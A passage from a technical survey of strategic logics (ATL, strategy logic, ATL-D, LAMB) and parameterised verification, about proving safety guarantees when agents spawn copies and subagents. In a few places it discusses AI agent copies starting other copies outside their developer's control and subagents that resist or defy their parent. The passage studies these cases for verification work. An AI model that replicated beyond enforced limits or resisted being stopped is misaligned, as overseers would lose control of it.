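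Together, the workers can force an overflow, so the formula ⟨⟨w₁, …, w₁₆⟩⟩F overflow is true. They can all create for four steps and then all submit, whatever the scheduler does. "The worker cannot force overflow" is therefore true of one player but misleading as a safety guarantee. If the descendants are full copies with the same goal as w₁, there is little reason to expect them to obstruct it.

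Alur and colleagues make a related point about invariants, properties that should hold in every reachable state. If φ is an invariant of a composite system, then ⟦a⟧G φ holds for every component a, meaning that no component can violate φ on its own. They note that this condition is necessary but not sufficient for φ to be an invariant. In the enlarged model, the condition holds for ¬overflow and each of the 17 players, including the scheduler, but overflow is still possible.

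With one original worker, a fixed coalition is enough to name the group, because every other worker is a descendant of w₁. It is not enough if two workers, a and b, are there from the start. A list of 32 workers is long enough for the first four steps, even if every worker creates a helper at each step. If only a creates in the first step, worker 3 is a's child. If only b does, worker 3 is b's child. The group "a and its descendants" is {a, 3} in the first case and {a} in the second, but the coalition in an ATL formula has the same members on every run. The coalition {a} leaves out a's helpers, and {a, 3} may include a helper of b.

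The difficulty is that the group's membership changes, not that the group is large. Goranko and Shkatov show that even an infinite set of agents can be reduced to a finite one when checking whether a single formula is satisfiable. A formula mentions only finitely many coalitions, and agents that belong to exactly the same ones can be treated as one agent. But the formula determines this grouping, so it is the same in every state of the game. Delegation in ATL has a similar limit. In *Refining and Delegating Strategic Ability in ATL* (2014), coalitions act on behalf of an agent, but their members come from a given set of players.

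Strategy logic does not solve the problem either, because its variables stand for strategies, not players. A formula can bind worker 3 to the strategy x, but it cannot bind "whichever workers agent a creates" to x.

An algorithm could easily handle such a group. The computation of predecessors uses the same coalition A for every state. If each state recorded which workers descend from a, the algorithm could instead look up the group's current members there and test whether they can force the next step. But the logic lacks a short way to write the question. In the alternating-time μ-calculus, which Alur and colleagues also define and which extends ATL with explicit fixed points, an engineer could list the cases one by one: if the group is now {a}, then {a} can force the next step; if it is {a, 3}, then {a, 3} can; and so on. With 30 workers besides a and b, there could be up to 2³⁰ cases,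 about a billion. Without a limit on the number of workers, no finite formula can list them all.

### Three kinds of fault

Three things can go wrong. The model may omit an event that can happen, as the first scheduler model omits creation. The language may have no way to refer to the relevant actors, such as the descendants of a. Finally, the available method may be unable to decide whether the model satisfies the formula.

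For ⟨⟨s⟩⟩G ¬overflow, the false assurance comes from omitting agent creation from the model, not from the logic. Once the model includes creation, the standard algorithm shows that the unchanged formula is false. Any verification method can give false assurance if the model is wrong, and an engineer who forgets that a valve can stick will have this problem in any formalism.

ATL supports a method that would have exposed the omission. Alur and colleagues note that if a component a satisfies ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F φ, then so does a composite system that contains a. The inference holds if the engineer checks the component against an environment player that can do anything the rest of the system might do. The scheduler's environment could then submit any number of jobs, so ⟨⟨s⟩⟩G ¬overflow would be false from the start.

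An environment that allows all the right runs can still be too weak. In one version of a game with the variables x and y, the environment can set y to true or false at every step. In another, it can also set y to the new value of x or to the opposite. The possible runs are the same in both versions, but only in the second can the environment ensure that x and y stay equal forever. An environment like the first is therefore too weak if, for example, real newcomers can react to another agent's choice within the same step.

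The objection is less convincing for claims of inability. In the enlarged model, ¬⟨⟨w₁⟩⟩F overflow is true even though the model includes creation and the algorithm makes no mistake. A defender of the logic can reply that the engineer chose the wrong formula, which is fair when the engineer could have used ⟨⟨w₁, …, w₁₆⟩⟩F overflow. But with two original workers, no fixed coalition is right on every run. The modeler could let one player choose the moves for a and all its descendants, which gives the correct answer under perfect information. But that model no longer includes the individual workers, so claims about them need a second model. The logic therefore has a gap here, though modelers can often work around it.

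Removing the limit on the number of workers also raises the question of decidability, because the set of states becomes infinite and the usual argument that the algorithm must stop no longer applies. In this example the computation would still end after five rounds, because all numbers from nine upward are equally unsafe, but in other systems it might not end.

Satisfiability, the question of whether any system could meet a specification, can also be decidable in one logic and undecidable in another. *Optimal Tableaux Method for Constructive Satisfiability Testing and Model Synthesis* (2014) explains that the question has several versions for ATL, because the model may contain only the agents in the formula, one more, or any number more. Allowing any number more reduces to allowing one more. Kacprzak and colleagues cite earlier proofs that ATL satisfiability is EXPTIME-complete, whether or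 not the number of agents is fixed. For strategy logic, Mogavero and colleagues prove that satisfiability is undecidable. They build on a sentence of the logic that is true only in games with infinitely many actions to encode the problem of covering an infinite grid with matching tiles.

Partial information can make the question undecidable even if the model is complete and ATL can name the actors. This can happen, for example, when the coalition consists of an agent and its copy, and the two have memory and observe different things.

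Memoryless strategies avoid this, but model checking can still require a lot of computation. Model checking for strategy logic with partial binding and knowledge operators is PSPACE-complete if the model lists all states and transitions, as He and colleagues show. If Boolean variables describe the model compactly, which is the practical choice for a list of 32 workers, the problem is complete for AEXP(poly), a class between nondeterministic exponential time and exponential space.

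## Ways of keeping the list of players fixed

An engineer who wants to keep using ATL or strategy logic, along with existing model checkers, can try to represent new agents within a fixed list of players. The engineer can list players in advance for agents that may appear later, count all newcomers as part of a single environment player, or treat an agent and everything it creates as one player. None of these encodings changes the definition of either logic, but each gives correct answers only for some claims.

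### Reserve players

The modeler lists N players, of which only a few are active at the start and the rest are held in reserve. A reserve player's only move is "idle" in every state where its agent does not exist yet. When an active player chooses "create", the transition function δ leads to a state where one reserve player has the moves of a working agent. The enlarged scheduler model, with its 16 places for workers, used this method. Some models of open multi-agent systems use a waiting state for a similar purpose.

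How the places are numbered affects which groups a formula can name. In the example with two original workers, a and b, worker 3 could be a child of either, so no fixed coalition matched "a and its descendants" on every run. Separate reserves for a and b avoid this problem. With 16 places per family (again 32 in total), the coalition of a and its 15 reserve players always contains all of a's descendants. It may also contain idle players, but they make no difference. In a system like FirmHive, which limits depth and branching, the modeler can give each position in the tree its own player. In the earlier 156-position example, the root's first child and its descendants always occupy the same 31 positions.

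This solution can make the model very large. If every active player has two moves, a state in which all N players are active has 2ᴺ move vectors, which is about a million for 20 players and about 9 × 10⁴⁶ for 156. The number of states grows too, because each state has to record which places are in use.

A compact description of the transitions saves space but may not save time. Laroussinie and colleagues show that computing predecessors in a compactly encoded structure is as hard as deciding whether some values for one group of Boolean variables make a formula true for all values of a second group. The standard algorithm takes exponential time on these structures.

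Reserve players enlarge the transition table much less if agents act one at a time. Alur and colleagues define turn-based asynchronous structures, in which an additional player picks whose turn it is and the chosen player alone determines the next state. With k players and n states there are at most on the order of k · n² transitions, so the table grows in proportion to the number of players. The modeler has to add fairness constraints so that the additional player can't ignore an agent forever. Model checking still takes polynomial time in the size of the structure. This approach may suit agents that run on separate machines and rarely act in step, though the states still have to record which agents exist.

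The proof covers at most N agents, however long the list is. In the scheduler example, the guarantee is true with room for eight workers and false with room for nine, so a successful check for N players is no evidence that the guarantee holds for N + 1. The model also has to specify what happens when a player chooses "create" and all places are taken. If the move has no effect, the model describes a system that refuses to create further agents. That is accurate when a supervising program enforces the limit, as FirmHive's framework can. The limit is only an assumption when copies start other copies on machines outside their developer's control, because nobody enforces it there.

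The modeler can at least make the assumption visible by having any attempt to create agent N + 1 lead to a state labelled "full". If ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬full is true, the list is long enough on every run. If it is false, the modeler can check ⟨⟨s⟩⟩G(¬full ∧ ¬overflow), which is true if the scheduler has a single strategy that prevents both events. Such a strategy would also work without the limit, because the systems with and without it behave identically until an agent tries to exceed it. In the scheduler example, this formula is false for every N because the scheduler cannot stop the workers from creating more workers.

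### An environment player for all newcomers

The modeler can avoid choosing N by letting one player, the environment, make the choices of every agent outside the coalition. Laroussinie and colleagues remark that a coalition and its opponents play as if they were two single players. What coalition A can achieve in one step depends only on the sets Next(q, A, m), each of which contains the states that can follow q when A chooses the joint move m. A can force the next state into ρ if one of these sets lies within ρ.

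Newcomers are therefore harmless to A if, for every state q and every joint move m of A, they add no state to Next(q, A, m) that the old opponents could not already bring about. A can then keep its old strategies, and with those strategies every run possible in the new game was already possible in the old one. So if ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ was true for an LTL property ψ, it remains true.

In the railway crossing, the controller can keep the train out forever by denying every request in q₁. Suppose a second driver arrives who can also request entry in q₀. The next state after q₀ could already be either q₀ or q₁, so the driver adds no new possibility and the controller can still keep the train out. But if the driver could take the train through the gate despite a denial, q₃ would become a possible successor of the move "deny", and the condition would fail. It also fails for the maintenance crew described earlier.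 Before the crew was added, the next state had to be q₃ when the train chose "enter" in q₂, but now it can also be q₂.

The condition also explains why, if ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F φ holds for a component whose environment may do anything, it also holds for any system that contains the component. The other components can only remove successors. Alur and colleagues contrast this with CTL, where the inference fails. Even if φ is true on some run of the component alone, the other components may never make the choices required for that run.

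Whether newcomers can react to A's move within the same step doesn't affect these claims. In the game with the variables x and y, each move of process a has the same possible successors whether or not the environment can react to the new value of x, so a has the same abilities in both cases.

So far the two games have had the same states, but a game with newcomers usually needs additional ones to record who exists. Alternating simulation extends the condition to this case. It is a relation between the states of an old and a new game, and it requires the following of any related pair q and q′:

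- the same propositions are true in q and q′;
- for every joint move m of A in q, A has a joint move m′ in q′ such that every possible successor of q′ under m′ is related to some possible successor of q under m.

For example, the modeler could relate the old state "train outside" to every new state in which the train is outside, however many drivers there are. Alternating simulation comes from a 1998 paper by Alur, Henzinger, Kupferman and Vardi, according to *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations* (2010), which adapts it to games with chance.

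The test is also exact for one class of formulas. *CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems* (2014) states that, in two-player games, the largest alternating simulation characterizes the fragments of ATL and ATL* that contain only claims about player 1. If the relation does not hold, some formula in these fragments is true in the old state and false in the new one. Specifications that also contain claims about what both players can achieve together require a stricter relation, because even alternating simulation combined with ordinary simulation is too weak for them.

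An algorithm can check the relation without examining each newcomer separately. The method in *Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations* (2012) uses one set of successor states for each pair of a state and a player 1 move, so there are at most as many sets as pairs, however many agents make up player 2. For example, 20 newcomers with two moves each have about a million combinations of moves, but if these can lead to only two different next states, the set contains just those two states.

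Alternating simulation can be stricter than necessary when an engineer cares only about whole runs and not about the step at which someone makes a choice. *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement* (2019) shows that a system can satisfy alternating-trace containment, a weaker relation based on sequences of events, without satisfying alternating simulation. The two relations coincide for deterministic systems.

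Using an environment player also has an advantage in strategy logic. The formula ∃y ∀x (s, y)(e, x) G ¬overflow binds the scheduler s and the environment e, so it remains a sentence however many agents e represents.

Treating newcomers as part of the environment makes the model pessimistic, because the modeler has to give the environment all the moves that newcomers might ever have. The scheduler's guarantee is then false even for a system that never has more than eight workers. Alur and colleagues use fairness constraints to make an environment less hostile. These exclude runs on which a player neglects certain moves forever. In their model of a message protocol, one such constraint rules out an environment that sends wrong acknowledgments forever. But fairness constraints can't rule out an overflow, because an overflow takes only finitely many steps and every finite run can continue as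 a fair one. The modeler would have to limit the environment's moves directly, for instance by recording the number of workers in the state.

Exaggerating the opponents' power is safe only for claims that A can do something. Real opponents may be weaker than the modeled ones, so A may be able to do things in reality that it cannot do in the model. A proof of ¬⟨⟨w₁⟩⟩F overflow against an all-powerful environment therefore doesn't show that w₁ is unable to force an overflow in the real system.

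The model does not represent newcomers individually, so no formula can put one of them into a coalition with an original player or express what a particular subagent knows or can do. The coalition ⟨⟨e⟩⟩ pools the powers of all outsiders, including unrelated agents.

### One player for an agent and its descendants

The modeler can merge an agent and its descendants into one player when a claim is about what the agent could do with the help of everything it creates. The merged player normally needs one move for every combination of its members' moves, but far fewer if the members are interchangeable. In the scheduler example, the result depends only on how many workers create, so a family of 16 needs 17 moves instead of 65,536.

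The number of players now stays constant however large the family becomes. But a concurrent game structure must also have a finite set of states, so a family that can grow forever still needs a size limit, or an abstraction that treats all sufficiently large families alike.

Under perfect information, the merged player can force exactly what the family can force as a coalition, because its strategy is the list of the members' strategies. The merger is especially simple if only one member acts at a time, for example when a parent waits for its subagent's result. *Satisfiability of ATL with strategy contexts* points out that in turn-based games any two strategies for different agents can be seen as a single strategy, because the agents never choose in the same state. The merged player then has the parent's moves in some states and the subagent's in others.

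Exact copies can behave as one player in a stronger sense. If they run the same program with the same memory, observations and random choices, they choose the same move at every step. Two copies with two moves each then have only two possible joint moves instead of four, and a thousand such copies also have only two. The copies are a single decision-maker, but their effects still differ from those of a single agent, since a thousand copies that each submit a job submit a thousand jobs.

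Copies on different machines soon observe different things, and a subagent with a clean context does so from the start. The agent and its copies and subagents are then a team in which each member has only partial information, and such a team can be weaker than a single player with all the observations.

Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026) illustrate the difference in *I Would If I Could* with two robots that carry an oxygen tank around a circular route connecting a salon, a balcony and the room of a patient called Bob. They can move the tank only if both go in the same direction. Bob's room is one step right from the salon and one step left from the balcony. Robot 1 detects a strong Wi-Fi signal only in Bob's room, so it can't tell the salon from the balcony. Robot 2 can recognize the warm balcony with its temperature sensor, but it can't tell the salon from Bob's room.

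Suppose the robots are in the salon and both can go either way. A single player with both sensors would notice that the signal is weak and the air is cool, conclude that the tank is in the salon, and move both robots to the right. As a team, the robots have no strategy that guarantees arrival in one step, because robot 1 would have to go right in the salon and left on the balcony, and it cannot distinguish the two. So a model that merges the robots makes ⟨⟨r₁, r₂⟩⟩X atBob true when it should be false.

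Merging the family into one player can only overstate what its members can force, because every strategy available to the separate members is also available to a merged player that observes at least as much as they do together. The encoding is therefore useful for safety proofs. If the merged player cannot force an overflow, the original worker and its descendants cannot force one either, however they share information. By contrast, a proof that the merged player can complete a task does not show that the actual agents can. When the family is on the opposing side of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, the family's information doesn't matter, because A must succeed against every move its opponents could make.

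Keeping the members separate makes verification harder. If the members have memory, merging them can turn an undecidable question into a decidable one, but the answer gives only an upper limit on what the team can do. If strategies are memoryless, an algorithm for teams guesses a strategy for each member that chooses the same move in states the member can't distinguish. It then removes the transitions that these strategies rule out and runs CTL model checking on what remains. The problem is Δ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it can be solved in polynomial time using a procedure that answers NP questions, and is among the hardest problems of that kind. Under perfect information, it can be solved in polynomial time without such a procedure.

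A model that merges a parent and its subagents into one player also cannot represent disagreement between them, such as when a subagent receives a different goal or stops following its parent's instructions. Analyzing whether a parent can stop a subagent that resists requires a model in which the two are separate players.

### Logics in which the game itself changes

Some recent logics let the game change, which raises the question of whether they also let the list of players change. One is ATL with Dynamic Actions (ATL-D), which Galimullin and colleagues introduce in their paper on the robots. ATL-D adds operators that grant actions to agents or revoke them. The formula [φ : α → A]⁺ψ means that ψ is true after the agents in A receive the action α in every state where φ is true. The corresponding operator with a minus sign revokes α, but an agent that would be left with no actions keeps all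 of its actions. In the version with perfect information, Robot 2 can at first only go left. Granting it "right" lets the robots reach Bob's room from the salon in one step.

ATL-D fits well with reserve players. Activating a reserve player means granting it actions other than "idle", and a limit on spawning means revoking "create". In the scheduler example, let the proposition "many" be true whenever there are five or more workers. Then

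[many : create → {w₁, …, w₁₆}]⁻ ⟨⟨s⟩⟩G ¬overflow

is true in the initial state. Four workers can at most become eight, and after that nobody can create another. The rule has to take effect at five workers and not at eight, because five workers that all create would become ten.

These operators make ATL-D strictly more expressive than ATL. No ATL formula can express, for every model, what an agent could do if it had an action it lacks. The logic with only granting and the logic with only revoking are also incomparable, so neither operator can replace the other. Yet model checking remains P-complete, as for ATL, because the algorithm only repeats the usual computation on a limited number of updated models. Deciding whether some sequence of updates up to a given size would make a formula true is NP-complete.

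An extended version also covers what agents know. Granting an action under a condition can show agents whether the condition holds. For example, Robot 2 may be allowed to go right only in the salon. If both robots learn this condition, then whenever they are in the salon, they both know where they are and can reach Bob's room in one step. Model checking for this version is Δ₂ᵖ-complete, the same complexity as without updates.

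But the agents and actions in ATL-D are finite sets that the modeler fixes at the start. The model already includes the effects of actions that no agent has yet, as disabled transitions that an update can enable. The formula specifies when the update happens, and no player chooses it. Galimullin and colleagues mention brand-new actions, and agents that grant or prohibit each other's actions, as future work.

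*Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2025) presents the Logic for ATL Model Building (LAMB), which can change more of the model. LAMB's operators change which propositions are true in a state, redirect a transition or add a new state, and a formula can combine these operations into larger updates. LAMB is strictly more expressive than HATL, a hybrid version of ATL whose formulas can name individual states, and HATL is strictly more expressive than ATL. Model checking is again P-complete, and finding an update of limited size that makes a given formula true is NP-complete.

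LAMB could add a state that represents the situation after an agent has copied itself, but it could not give the copy its own moves, because the set of agents is fixed. The paper's conclusion lists changing the number of agents among the changes that LAMB cannot capture. Adding an agent is harder than adding a state, probably because it changes every existing transition. A model with |S| states, |Act| actions and |Agt| agents has |S| · |Act|^|Agt| transitions, so one with four states, two actions and three agents has 32. A fifth state adds eight transitions and leaves the existing ones unchanged. A fourth agent doubles the total to 64, and every existing combination of actions must be extended with an action for the new agent.

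In both ATL-D and LAMB, the formula determines the changes. *On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) defines Strategic Update Logic for weighted graphs. This logic is closer to agent creation because players change the game while it is running. A traveller moves along the edges of a graph. Before each move, a demon can remove edges and an angel can add edges, each up to a limit on the edges' total weight. A change lasts until the demon or the angel reverses it. A formula can state, for example, that the demon has a strategy with limit n that keeps the traveller away from certain states, whatever the traveller does and whatever the angel does with limit m.

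In one example, the demon is a security engineer and the traveller is a user of a computer system. The engineer has already removed the paths to the administration module, and the user is in an error state. If the engineer and the angel can each spend two units per step, the angel can help the user reach the module by building new connections faster than the engineer can block them. If the angel has only one unit, the engineer can keep the user out forever.

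Strategic Update Logic is strictly more expressive than CTL and than its fragments with only a demon or only an angel. The two fragments are incomparable in expressiveness, and model checking is PSPACE-complete for each. A demon alone can only remove edges, so the number of changes on any run is at most the number of edges, and an angel alone can only add missing edges. Together they can take the graph through exponentially many versions, and Catta and colleagues place model checking for the full logic in EXPSPACE. Model checking takes polynomial time in obstruction logic, an older, related logic in which removed edges return after each move.

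This game also has a fixed set of participants (one angel, one demon and one traveller) and a fixed set of states. A new edge gives the traveller another option but does not add anyone who could choose a strategy. Catta and colleagues leave coalitions of several angels and demons to future work, but such coalitions would not by themselves allow a new angel to appear during a run.

*The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics* (Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research program for logics that can express that a system is safe now and will still be safe after a given change. It includes the number of agents among the things updates should be able to change. An update that adds an agent would have to specify the new agent's moves in every state and the result of combining each of them with the other players' moves. With reserve players, the modeler has to write down the same information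 before the run begins.

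## Verification for any number of agents that stays constant

A proof about a model with N reserve players covers at most N agents. Parameterised verification tries to prove a property for every number of agents at once. The engineer describes how one agent behaves, and an algorithm decides whether the property holds however many such agents the system contains. In each system, the number of agents stays constant during a run. Roupin (2026), in *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters*, calls this number "unbounded (but fixed at each peculiar instance)".

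Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2016) applied this approach to ATL in *Parameterised Model Checking for Alternating-time Temporal Logic*. They knew of no earlier method for verifying strategic properties of systems with an unlimited number of agents.

### One description for games of every size

A parameterised concurrent game structure is a finite description of infinitely many games. It consists of:

- a finite set of agent templates, each of which can generate any number of identical agents;
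- a finite set of concrete agents, such as a controller, that occur exactly once in every game;
- finite sets of local states and actions, with one or more initial local states for each template and concrete agent;
- a labelling function, which gives the propositions true in each local state;
- a function d̂, which gives the actions available to an agent in each local state;
- a function δ̂, which gives an agent's next local state. It depends on the agent's current local state, its own action and the set of actions that the other agents perform in the same step.

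With k templates, a vector n = (n₁, …, nₖ) fixes how many agents each template generates. For example, two templates, a controller and the vector (2, 1) give a game with four players. The game for n, written S(n), is an ordinary concurrent game structure whose states list the local state of every agent. Each proposition is labelled with an agent, so (lock, (1,2)) is true when the second agent from template 1 holds the lock.

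Each game therefore still has a fixed list of players, but the description does not contain it. The function δ̂ does not need the list because its last argument is a set, which has the same form whether there are three other agents or three hundred. As a result, an agent can react to whether another agent performs an action, but not to which agents perform it or how many do.

Templates suit copies, which start out identical. Templates can also represent subagents of finitely many kinds. For example, three templates could represent FirmHive's agents for directories, files and functions, if the modeler reduces their tasks to finitely many local states.

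### Coalitions that contain variables

Parameterised ATL (PATL) allows coalitions to contain variables as well as concrete agents. Each variable belongs to a template and ranges over the agents generated from it. In a protocol where agents share a lock, the statement "every agent can eventually take the lock" becomes

∀v ⟨⟨v⟩⟩F (lock, v).

To evaluate it, one proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a number n of agents. The variable v then ranges over (1,1), …, (1,n).
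2. Replace the quantifier with a conjunction. For n = 2, this is ⟨⟨(1,1)⟩⟩F (lock, (1,1)) ∧ ⟨⟨(1,2)⟩⟩F (lock, (1,2)).
3. Evaluate each part as in ATL. The first part is true if agent (1,1) has a strategy that gets it the lock on every run, whatever (1,2) does. The second part may rely on a different strategy, so the formula does not require both agents to succeed on the same run.
4. Since the agents are interchangeable, both parts have the same truth value, and it is enough to check the first.
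5. Repeat this for every n.

The parameterised model-checking problem is to decide whether a formula with m variables is true in S(n) for every n ≥ m, which means checking infinitely many systems. If there are several templates, m and n are vectors. In the lock example, each increase of n adds an opponent without changing the formula. Two variables from the same template must stand for different agents, so the coalition {v, u} always has two members.

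### Why the agents and formulas are restricted

Kouvaros and Lomuscio assume that each agent observes only its own local state. If agents saw the full state, which has one entry per agent, they could count the agents and behave differently depending on the number. Earlier work had shown that the parameterised problem is undecidable in that case.

Strategies are memoryless because ATL model checking with memory and partial information is undecidable even for one fixed number of agents. A modeler can still give an agent a small memory by including that memory in the agent's local state. An AI agent's context is also finite, but it has far too many possible contents for a template to list.

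Strategies must also be uniform, which means that an agent always chooses the same action in the same local state. This is because the agent, like the robots with the oxygen tank, cannot react to what it does not observe.

The restrictions on formulas require all quantifiers to be at the front, which prevents formulas from counting agents. Suppose that agents start in a state A and can move to a state B, which they never leave. The formula "some agent is in A and can reach B at a moment when some agent is still in A", whose second quantifier is not at the front, is true with two agents and false with one. Each further nested quantifier raises the required number by one.

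The operator X ("next") can have a similar effect. If agents act one at a time and each must act once before the next round begins, counting the steps in a round gives the number of agents. So PATL formulas may not use X in the parameterised problem. This rules out Laroussinie's formula with p and p′, for example, but not the scheduler's guarantee ⟨⟨s⟩⟩G ¬overflow.

### The proof of undecidability

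Even with all these restrictions, no algorithm solves the problem for every parameterised structure. Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove this with broadcast protocols, which consist of any number of identical processes. In each step, one process sends a message, all the others receive it, and every process changes its state according to fixed rules.

For these protocols, liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, were already known to be undecidable when the number of processes is left open. The difficulty is that the number of processes in a given state has no upper limit across all systems, so it can serve as a counter. Roupin recalls the classic result that it is undecidable whether a program with two counters, which it can increase, decrease and test for zero, ever reaches a given state.

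The proof turns a broadcast protocol into a parameterised game structure. The template has the same states as a process, and for each message a it has the actions "send a" and "receive a". Two rules are enough:

- an agent that chooses "send a" can change its state only if the set of the others' actions is {receive a};
- an agent that chooses "receive a" can change its state only if this set is {send a, receive a}.

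If two agents send at once, then for each of them the others' actions include "send a", so no transition exists. Every step therefore has exactly one sender, and the game with n agents has the same runs as the protocol with n processes. No algorithm can decide liveness for broadcast protocols. Since PATL can express liveness, no algorithm can solve the parameterised problem either.

The proof relies on the limited counting that sets of actions allow. An agent can tell whether it is the only one performing an action, because if another agent performs it too, the action also appears in the set of the others' actions.

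### A decidable class and its counter abstraction

A lock needs this ability, since an agent may take the lock only if no other agent does so in the same step. Kouvaros and Lomuscio use the idea to define a class of systems for which the parameterised problem is decidable. Systems in this class must satisfy mutual exclusion and starvation freedom.

Mutual exclusion requires every local state to be either a resource state or a non-resource state, and every initial state to be a non-resource state. Only one agent per step can enter a resource state, but any number can enter a non-resource state in the same step. An agent that leaves a resource state releases the resource and returns to an initial state.

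Starvation freedom excludes systems that use up their agents. Suppose an agent can take the lock only if another agent performs an action c, and c sends this other agent into a state it can never leave. Taking the lock then uses up at least one helper, so the number of times an agent can take it depends on the number of agents. Starvation freedom requires that if one agent's transition depends on another agent's action, the action leaves the agent performing it in the same state, so that this agent can repeat it.

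For systems in this class, a single finite model replaces the infinite family of games. The technique is counter abstraction, here in its coarsest form, which records only whether the number of agents in a local state is zero or not. An abstract state contains:

- the exact local states of the concrete agents and of the agents that the formula's variables stand for;
- for each template, the set of local states that at least one of the remaining agents occupies.

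For instance, a template with five local states has at most 2⁵ = 32 such sets, however many agents there are. The model does not record how many agents share a state, so in the next step some of them may stay while others leave.

By the main theorem, a formula is true for every number of agents if and only if it is true in the abstract model. If it is true in the abstract model, it is true in every concrete game, because every run of a concrete game corresponds to a run of the abstract model, where the named agents can use the same strategies. If it is false in the abstract model, it is also false in some concrete game. The proof constructs this game by adding enough helper agents to perform every action on which some transition depends. Starvation freedom ensures that these helpers never run out. Without it, the abstract model could contain a run in which an agent takes the lock forever,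 which no finite number of helpers would allow.

The method does not cover claims about what agents know. Kouvaros and Lomuscio had developed a separate counter abstraction for such claims in robot swarms, but it seemingly cannot handle strategic abilities. They left combining the two methods to future work.

### Trains with and without priority

Their example is a railway with two templates, one for prioritised trains and one for normal trains, and a concrete agent as controller. All trains run through a tunnel that has room for one. The controller may admit a normal train only when no prioritised train is requesting entry. Kouvaros and Lomuscio check three claims for any number of trains:

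| Claim | Reported result |
|---|---|
| One prioritised train can keep all normal trains out of the tunnel forever | false |
| Two prioritised trains can do so together | true |
| The controller can ensure that there is never more than one train in the tunnel | true |

Their explanation is that a single prioritised train has to leave the tunnel and is not requesting entry at that moment, so the controller can turn to a normal train. With two prioritised trains, one can keep requesting entry while the other is in the tunnel.

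The result for a single train is doubtful, however. Under the published transition rules, a waiting train may repeat its request instead of entering, and the controller cannot turn to normal trains in any step when a prioritised train makes a request. One prioritised train could therefore keep all normal trains out by requesting entry at every step. The reported result would require an extra rule that a train must enter when the controller admits it.

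The example also seems to violate starvation freedom as defined, because the controller's reaction depends on a train's request, and the first request moves the train from "outside" to "waiting". The theorem does not rely on the example, but an engineer would have to check the conditions carefully before applying the theorem to a real system.

### Probabilities and a jammed channel

In *Parameterised Verification of Strategic Properties in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2020) extend the approach to probabilistic systems. They study the highest probability with which a coalition can guarantee an outcome, and how that probability changes with the number of agents.

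Every agent in their model has a null action that changes nothing and that no other agent can notice. As with the neutral moves described earlier, a larger system never increases the coalition's best probability, so the smallest system that contains the coalition gives an upper bound. An abstract model like the one above gives a lower bound, because it lets the opponents do anything that any number of agents could do. For goals with a time limit, sufficiently large systems come arbitrarily close to this lower bound, and the method always finds an answer. For other goals, the method may search through ever larger systems without stopping.

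In their experiment, an agent tries to send three messages within 15 steps over any of four channels, while the other agents can jam channels. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.4 on a free channel and 0.1 on a jammed one. Over 15 attempts, the chance of at least three successes is therefore about 97% if no channel is jammed and about 18% if all are. The agent's best probability reached its minimum at five agents, when four opponents can jam all four channels. Computing both bounds took about 5 seconds, compared with about 450 seconds for the five-agent system alone.

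The result, five, is correct even though no transition counts agents, because a second attacker on the same channel has no additional effect. In the scheduler example, by contrast, the effects of the jobs accumulate.

### Cutoffs

A cutoff is a number of agents such that checking a property in systems up to that size settles it for all sizes. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a class of systems in which the cutoff is the number of different agents the formula refers to. In these systems, either one agent acts alone in a step or all agents perform the same action together. The formulas can express what is true on every run and what agents know, again without "next".

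The proof compares a system of k agents with a larger one. Removing the additional agents' actions from any run of the larger system gives a run of the smaller one. Conversely, the additional agents can imitate agent 1. Whenever agent 1 acts alone, they each repeat its action in turn, so they are ready whenever all agents have to act together. The imitation adds steps in which nothing changes for the k agents in the formula. The truth of a formula with "next" could depend on these steps, which is another reason to exclude that operator.

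The paper's example has robots on separate tracks, each with a sensor that may be off by one position. A robot halts when its sensor shows 3 or more, and it should stop in the region between positions 2 and 4. One claim is that a robot never leaves this region after entering it. The claim is about one robot, so a check with one robot proves it for any number. A check with two robots shows, for any number of robots, that a halted robot always knows that every other robot is in the region but does not always know that the others have halted. This second check took less than 0.1 seconds, while the ordinary model checker had not finished building the model for 90 robots after an hour.

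This cutoff is small because the agents barely affect one another. The scheduler's guarantee first fails with nine workers, so any cutoff for it must be at least nine, even though the formula does not mention any worker.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio later asked, in *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, how many faulty agents a system of any size can tolerate. A second template describes the faulty agents, which may, for example, flip a variable or fail to update it. The check covers all systems with at most one faulty agent for every λ agents. A similar template could represent malfunctioning copies of an AI agent, although the paper's specifications concern runs and knowledge rather than strategic ability.

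### Safety checks without a cutoff

Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020), in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, use a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a program that decides whether a logical formula about data such as numbers or arrays has a solution. They represent each variable of a template as an array of unspecified length, with one cell per agent. Their method needs neither a cutoff nor a finite abstraction.

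The search runs backward from a formula for the unsafe states, such as "there are two different agents in the restricted area", and computes a formula for the states that can lead there in one step. It repeats this until an initial state satisfies the formula, in which case the system is unsafe for some number of agents, or until no new states appear, in which case it is safe for every number. The search always stops if the conditions on actions and the unsafe formula satisfy a syntactic requirement called locality.

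In their example, a cannon defends a position that robots can reach only through waypoint A or waypoint B. The cannon can block one waypoint with an electromagnetic pulse and fire at the other. If each shot destroys every robot at the waypoint, the defense works against any number of attackers. If each shot is guaranteed to destroy only one robot, two that arrive together may get through, which a check with a single attacker would miss.

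Felli and colleagues point out that their method checks whether unsafe states are reachable, not whether some agent has a strategy to prevent them. An engineer can use it to verify a particular defensive program but not to find out whether any program would work.

### Other logics with quantifiers

Several recent strategic logics have richer quantifiers than ATL, but they quantify over actions or strategies, whereas PATL quantifies over agents. In *First-Order Coalition Logic*, Catta, Galimullin and Murano quantify over the actions of a single step. In a game with two players, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X φ becomes ∃x ∀y ((x, y))φ, meaning that player 1 has an action x such that φ holds next whatever action y player 2 chooses. The logic has a complete set of axioms, the first for any variant of strategy logic. But the inner brackets contain one entry per player, so adding a third player would require a different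 formula.

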